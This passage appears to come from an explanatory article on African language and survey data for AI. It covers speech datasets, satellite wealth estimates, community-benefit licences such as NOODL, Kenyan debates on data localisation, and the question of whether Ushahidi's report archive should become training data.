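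The loop is real, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. In 2024 OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model the same easy school science questions in several languages. It answered about 95 per cent correctly in English, 87 per cent in Swahili, 75 per cent in Hausa and 66 per cent in Yoruba. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had scored 26 per cent in Hausa and 27 per cent in Yoruba, little better than guessing among four answers. The scores probably rose because a larger model can learn science mainly from English and apply it in Hausa. The amount of African text online did not triple between the two models. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap on tests like this has probably narrowed further. But written multiple-choice questions are much easier than a conversation with a farmer on a bad phone line, and most African languages have far fewer speakers than Hausa.

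English data is harder to reuse for speech, because a recogniser has to learn the sounds of each language. To supply recordings of African languages, the African Next Voices project used $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation. Its research teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded about 9,000 hours of people talking about everyday matters such as farming, health and school. The recordings cover 18 languages, including Kikuyu, Dholuo, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and Tshivenda. The average of 500 hours a language is a lot for Tshivenda but very little compared with English. OpenAI trained the first version of its speech recogniser, Whisper, on roughly 438,000 hours of English in 2022. Rotich advised the Gates Foundation, but nothing connects her with the grant.

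The research teams say they obtained informed consent and paid the speakers, which is better than scraping recordings from the web. But they also intended the recordings for open use, so a recording of a woman describing her maize crop in Dholuo may help train a farm-advice service, a bank's call-centre system or a program that imitates voices. Her consent is informed only if somebody explained these possible uses to her in a language she speaks well. It is also hard to reverse, because deleting her recording from the dataset does not remove its effect on models already trained on it.

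### People whom no dataset records

More hours of recorded Dholuo will not help a Dholuo speaker whose village no survey team has visited. A Kenyan who speaks perfect English but has no phone is missing from payment records and maps built from text messages. A missing language makes a service work badly for the people who try to use it, whereas people missing from the data are left out of decisions that others make with it, such as where to build a clinic.

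Atlas AI works on the second problem. According to CIO Africa, it analyses and predicts crop yields, economic well-being and other indicators in developing countries. Its founders, David Lobell, Marshall Burke and Stefano Ermon, are Stanford researchers who published the basic method for estimating wealth with several colleagues in 2020. They began with household surveys from about 20,000 African villages. The survey teams had asked about each family's possessions and housing, such as whether it had a fridge, a radio or a solid floor. The researchers combined each family's answers into a wealth score and averaged the scores for each village.

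They then paired each score with satellite images of the same place by day and by night, and trained a neural network to predict the score from the images. They didn't specify which features the network should use, but it may use roads, roofing, farmland and night-time lights, because these tend to go with wealth. To test the network, the researchers left whole countries out of the training data and compared its predictions for those countries with the surveys.

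In those countries the network explained about 70 per cent of the variation in wealth between villages. The unexplained 30 per cent implies a typical error of about 55 per cent of the standard deviation between villages (the square root of 0.3). Estimates this accurate can identify a poor region, but they are unreliable for deciding which of two neighbouring villages gets a grant. The network was worse at estimating change, which governments need to know to judge whether a programme worked. It explained at most half of the variation in how districts' wealth had changed over time. Atlas AI's commercial estimates may be more accurate than this early research.

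Unlike the people who agreed to be interviewed for the surveys, the people in the pictures gave no consent, and most will never know that a computer has estimated how poor they are. Data protection law gives them little help because it covers information about identifiable people, which usually excludes an average for a whole village. A wrong estimate can still deprive every family there of a clinic or a cash grant.

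Asking everyone in a satellite image for consent would be impossible, and the method covers people who have no phone and no way to make themselves heard. A reasonable substitute would be to publish the estimates with their margins of error and give villages a way to challenge them. Even with such challenges, the method cannot find a destitute widow in a prosperous suburb or show whether women in a household own anything.

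Some projects combine satellite images with data that people knowingly provide. Lungati describes how the Local Development Research Institute collects data from farmers, adds satellite imagery to predict yields and crop stress, and sends the farmers personal recommendations in return. Rotich has made no known statement about satellite estimates, although she joined the board of a company that sells them.

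### Conditional licences for language data

People who want communities to control their language data also demand, above all, that those communities get something back. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) records a panel on this at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. The moderator, Mark Irura of the Mozilla Foundation, said that Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech, held over 30,000 hours in more than 180 languages. Mozilla has released these recordings under CC0, a legal tool with which an owner gives up all rights. Anyone, from a student in Kisumu to the world's richest companies, can therefore use them free of charge without owing the speakers anything.

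Melissa Omino, CIPIT's director, told the panel that "ownership and consent are two completely different things". Consent lets someone accept or refuse once, on terms that somebody else wrote, while an owner can set the terms, change them for the next user and ask for a share. Omino also distinguished the people who keep a language alive from those who build a dataset of it, since a university that records Dholuo for a year would not usually think of itself as owning the language. She said that communities often want lasting local benefits more than cash.

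Omino presented a new licence, spelled "Litiyabodo" in the session record. This is almost certainly the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), drawn up by African legal researchers led from the University of Pretoria. The "Noodle license" that another panellist mentioned is probably the same one. In outline, the licence lets users in Africa and other developing countries copy, adapt and build on the data if they credit its source. Users in richer countries must also agree to return some benefit to the community, in money or in another form such as training or equipment.

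The idea has a precedent in the Nagoya Protocol, which the South African lawyer Deshni Govender cited on the panel. Under that treaty, a company that develops a drug from a country's plants is supposed to share the benefits with the country. But a plant sample is easier to trace than a recording. Once a firm has mixed 500 hours of Hausa with a million hours of other speech, an outsider would find it hard to prove that the firm used the Hausa. Licences of this kind also rest largely on copyright, and courts in some countries may decide that training a model does not require the owner's permission.

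Somebody must also negotiate for the community. A few thousand speakers in one district could perhaps elect a committee, but Swahili has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and no one has authority to sign for them. Govender also pointed out that exploitation often happens within African countries, "under the guise of the open collaboration concept". A Nairobi company that profited from recordings made in a poor northern county would count as a developing-country user and might owe the speakers nothing.

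Even so, a conditional licence is probably worth having for a new dataset with a clear group of speakers. Large companies have lawyers who read licences, and some companies will pay for the data or avoid using it even when nobody could catch them. Some foreign researchers will also avoid it, including those who might have built something useful in the language. Rotich is not known to have commented on NOODL or on community ownership.

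### Should the data stay at home?

Governments can also use a less precise measure, data localisation, which requires data to be stored within the country. When the World Bank urged Kenya to loosen its data rules in 2023, Techweez (2023) objected that the timing was terrible because the authorities were still investigating Worldcoin, a company that had offered Kenyans cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes. Techweez conceded that local storage alone does not protect anyone, but valued it because it allows Kenyan courts to deal with misuse.

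Microsoft has argued against "overly restrictive" localisation. In *Breaking data barriers*, its government affairs director, Gyekye, says that such rules and limits on cross-border transfers hold back innovation and trade, and that African firms need to move data between countries to grow. Microsoft has a direct commercial interest in this because it rents out cloud computing, and every country that demands local storage may force it to build or hire a data centre there, or give up customers. Gyekye accepts, however, that partnerships must do more than expand markets for global firms, and that more of the value should stay in Africa.

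Organisations that don't sell cloud services make much the same argument. *Which Way for Data Localisation in Africa*, by the African digital rights group CIPESA, favours flexible data flows under common rules. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, points to the efficiency and greater security of international cloud services. Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data centre capacity, according to GSMA. A strict localisation rule would therefore make a small Kenyan developer compete for scarce local servers, while a foreign rival could train its models wherever computing was cheapest. Even ODPC's *Data without Borders* (2026), a report on the Kenyan data regulator's website, presents international transfers as an opportunity for the country.

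Ndemo, by then Kenya's ambassador to the European Union, seems at first to agree with Microsoft. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025) summarises his view that African governments were regulating data before they understood what it could do for people, and should show citizens the benefits first. Kojo Boakye of Meta agreed, and cited Europe's weak technology sector as a warning against over-regulation. The moderator objected, and an audience member who works with the African Union Commission complained that big technology firms tend to avoid the national meetings where governments write the rules.

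At the same forum, Wakabi Wairagala of CIPESA said a rights-based system needs, among other things, protection from surveillance and an independent body that can impose penalties. Surveillance is a serious objection to localisation because a state that keeps all its citizens' data within its borders can search it more easily.

Three months later, though, Ndemo himself asked for localisation. In *AI sovereignty in Kenya*, Ndemo and Ragnet (2025) called it critical for national security to keep sensitive health, financial and government data inside the country, and proposed data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and bargain over its use. Ndemo's two positions are compatible if he wants light rules for most data and strict ones for a short list of sensitive records, which is probably the most sensible policy available. It would not protect African Next Voices, however, because anyone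 abroad can copy an open dataset.

Rotich served under Ndemo on the 2019 taskforce and has advised Microsoft's African programme. Neither fact shows that she shares their views, and she has no known public position on localisation.

### Ushahidi's archive as training data

Ushahidi, which Rotich co-founded, has had to take a position because its archive of reports, some of them in local languages, is the kind of material that AI developers lack. In *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*, Lungati asks whether Ushahidi should open these datasets to improve how AI systems represent the people who sent the reports. She writes that her instinct "was, and still is, yes". But she now thinks the old assumptions about openness do not fully hold, because releasing the data without safeguards could expose people to harm and let others profit without giving anything back.

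Lungati says that Ushahidi worked with the company Dataminr on AI models that automatically sort, translate and locate messages, work that volunteers did by hand after the Haiti earthquake. The models helped Ushahidi analyse millions of tweets during Kenya's protests against a finance bill in June 2024. Posting a public tweet is a weaker form of consent than texting Ushahidi, since the person may never have heard of the organisation. A government might also want a map of protesters.

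Lungati plans a new service called Distant Voices, with a shared pool of data that could train AI systems and let people learn from past reports. As a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she is studying how communities might govern a dataset before anyone shares it, which licences could prevent exploitation, how to return benefits, and what an organisation owes people once their data has trained a model. There are no settled rules yet. Lungati is also raising these questions as Ushahidi's current director, and Rotich has not publicly endorsed or rejected them.

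The hardest part of the plan may be deciding whose permission counts. Lungati writes of helping "deployers" share their datasets, but deployers cannot consent for the people who texted them, just as the organisers in Haiti could not. In 2008 nobody could have told a witness that her message might train a commercial chatbot, and many people who sent reports have since changed their numbers or died. A model can also repeat parts of its training data word for word, so a name that a volunteer failed to remove years ago could appear in a stranger's conversation. It would be safer to keep the old reports out of training unless Ushahidi can reach the senders, and to ask new senders about AI separately from asking what they saw.
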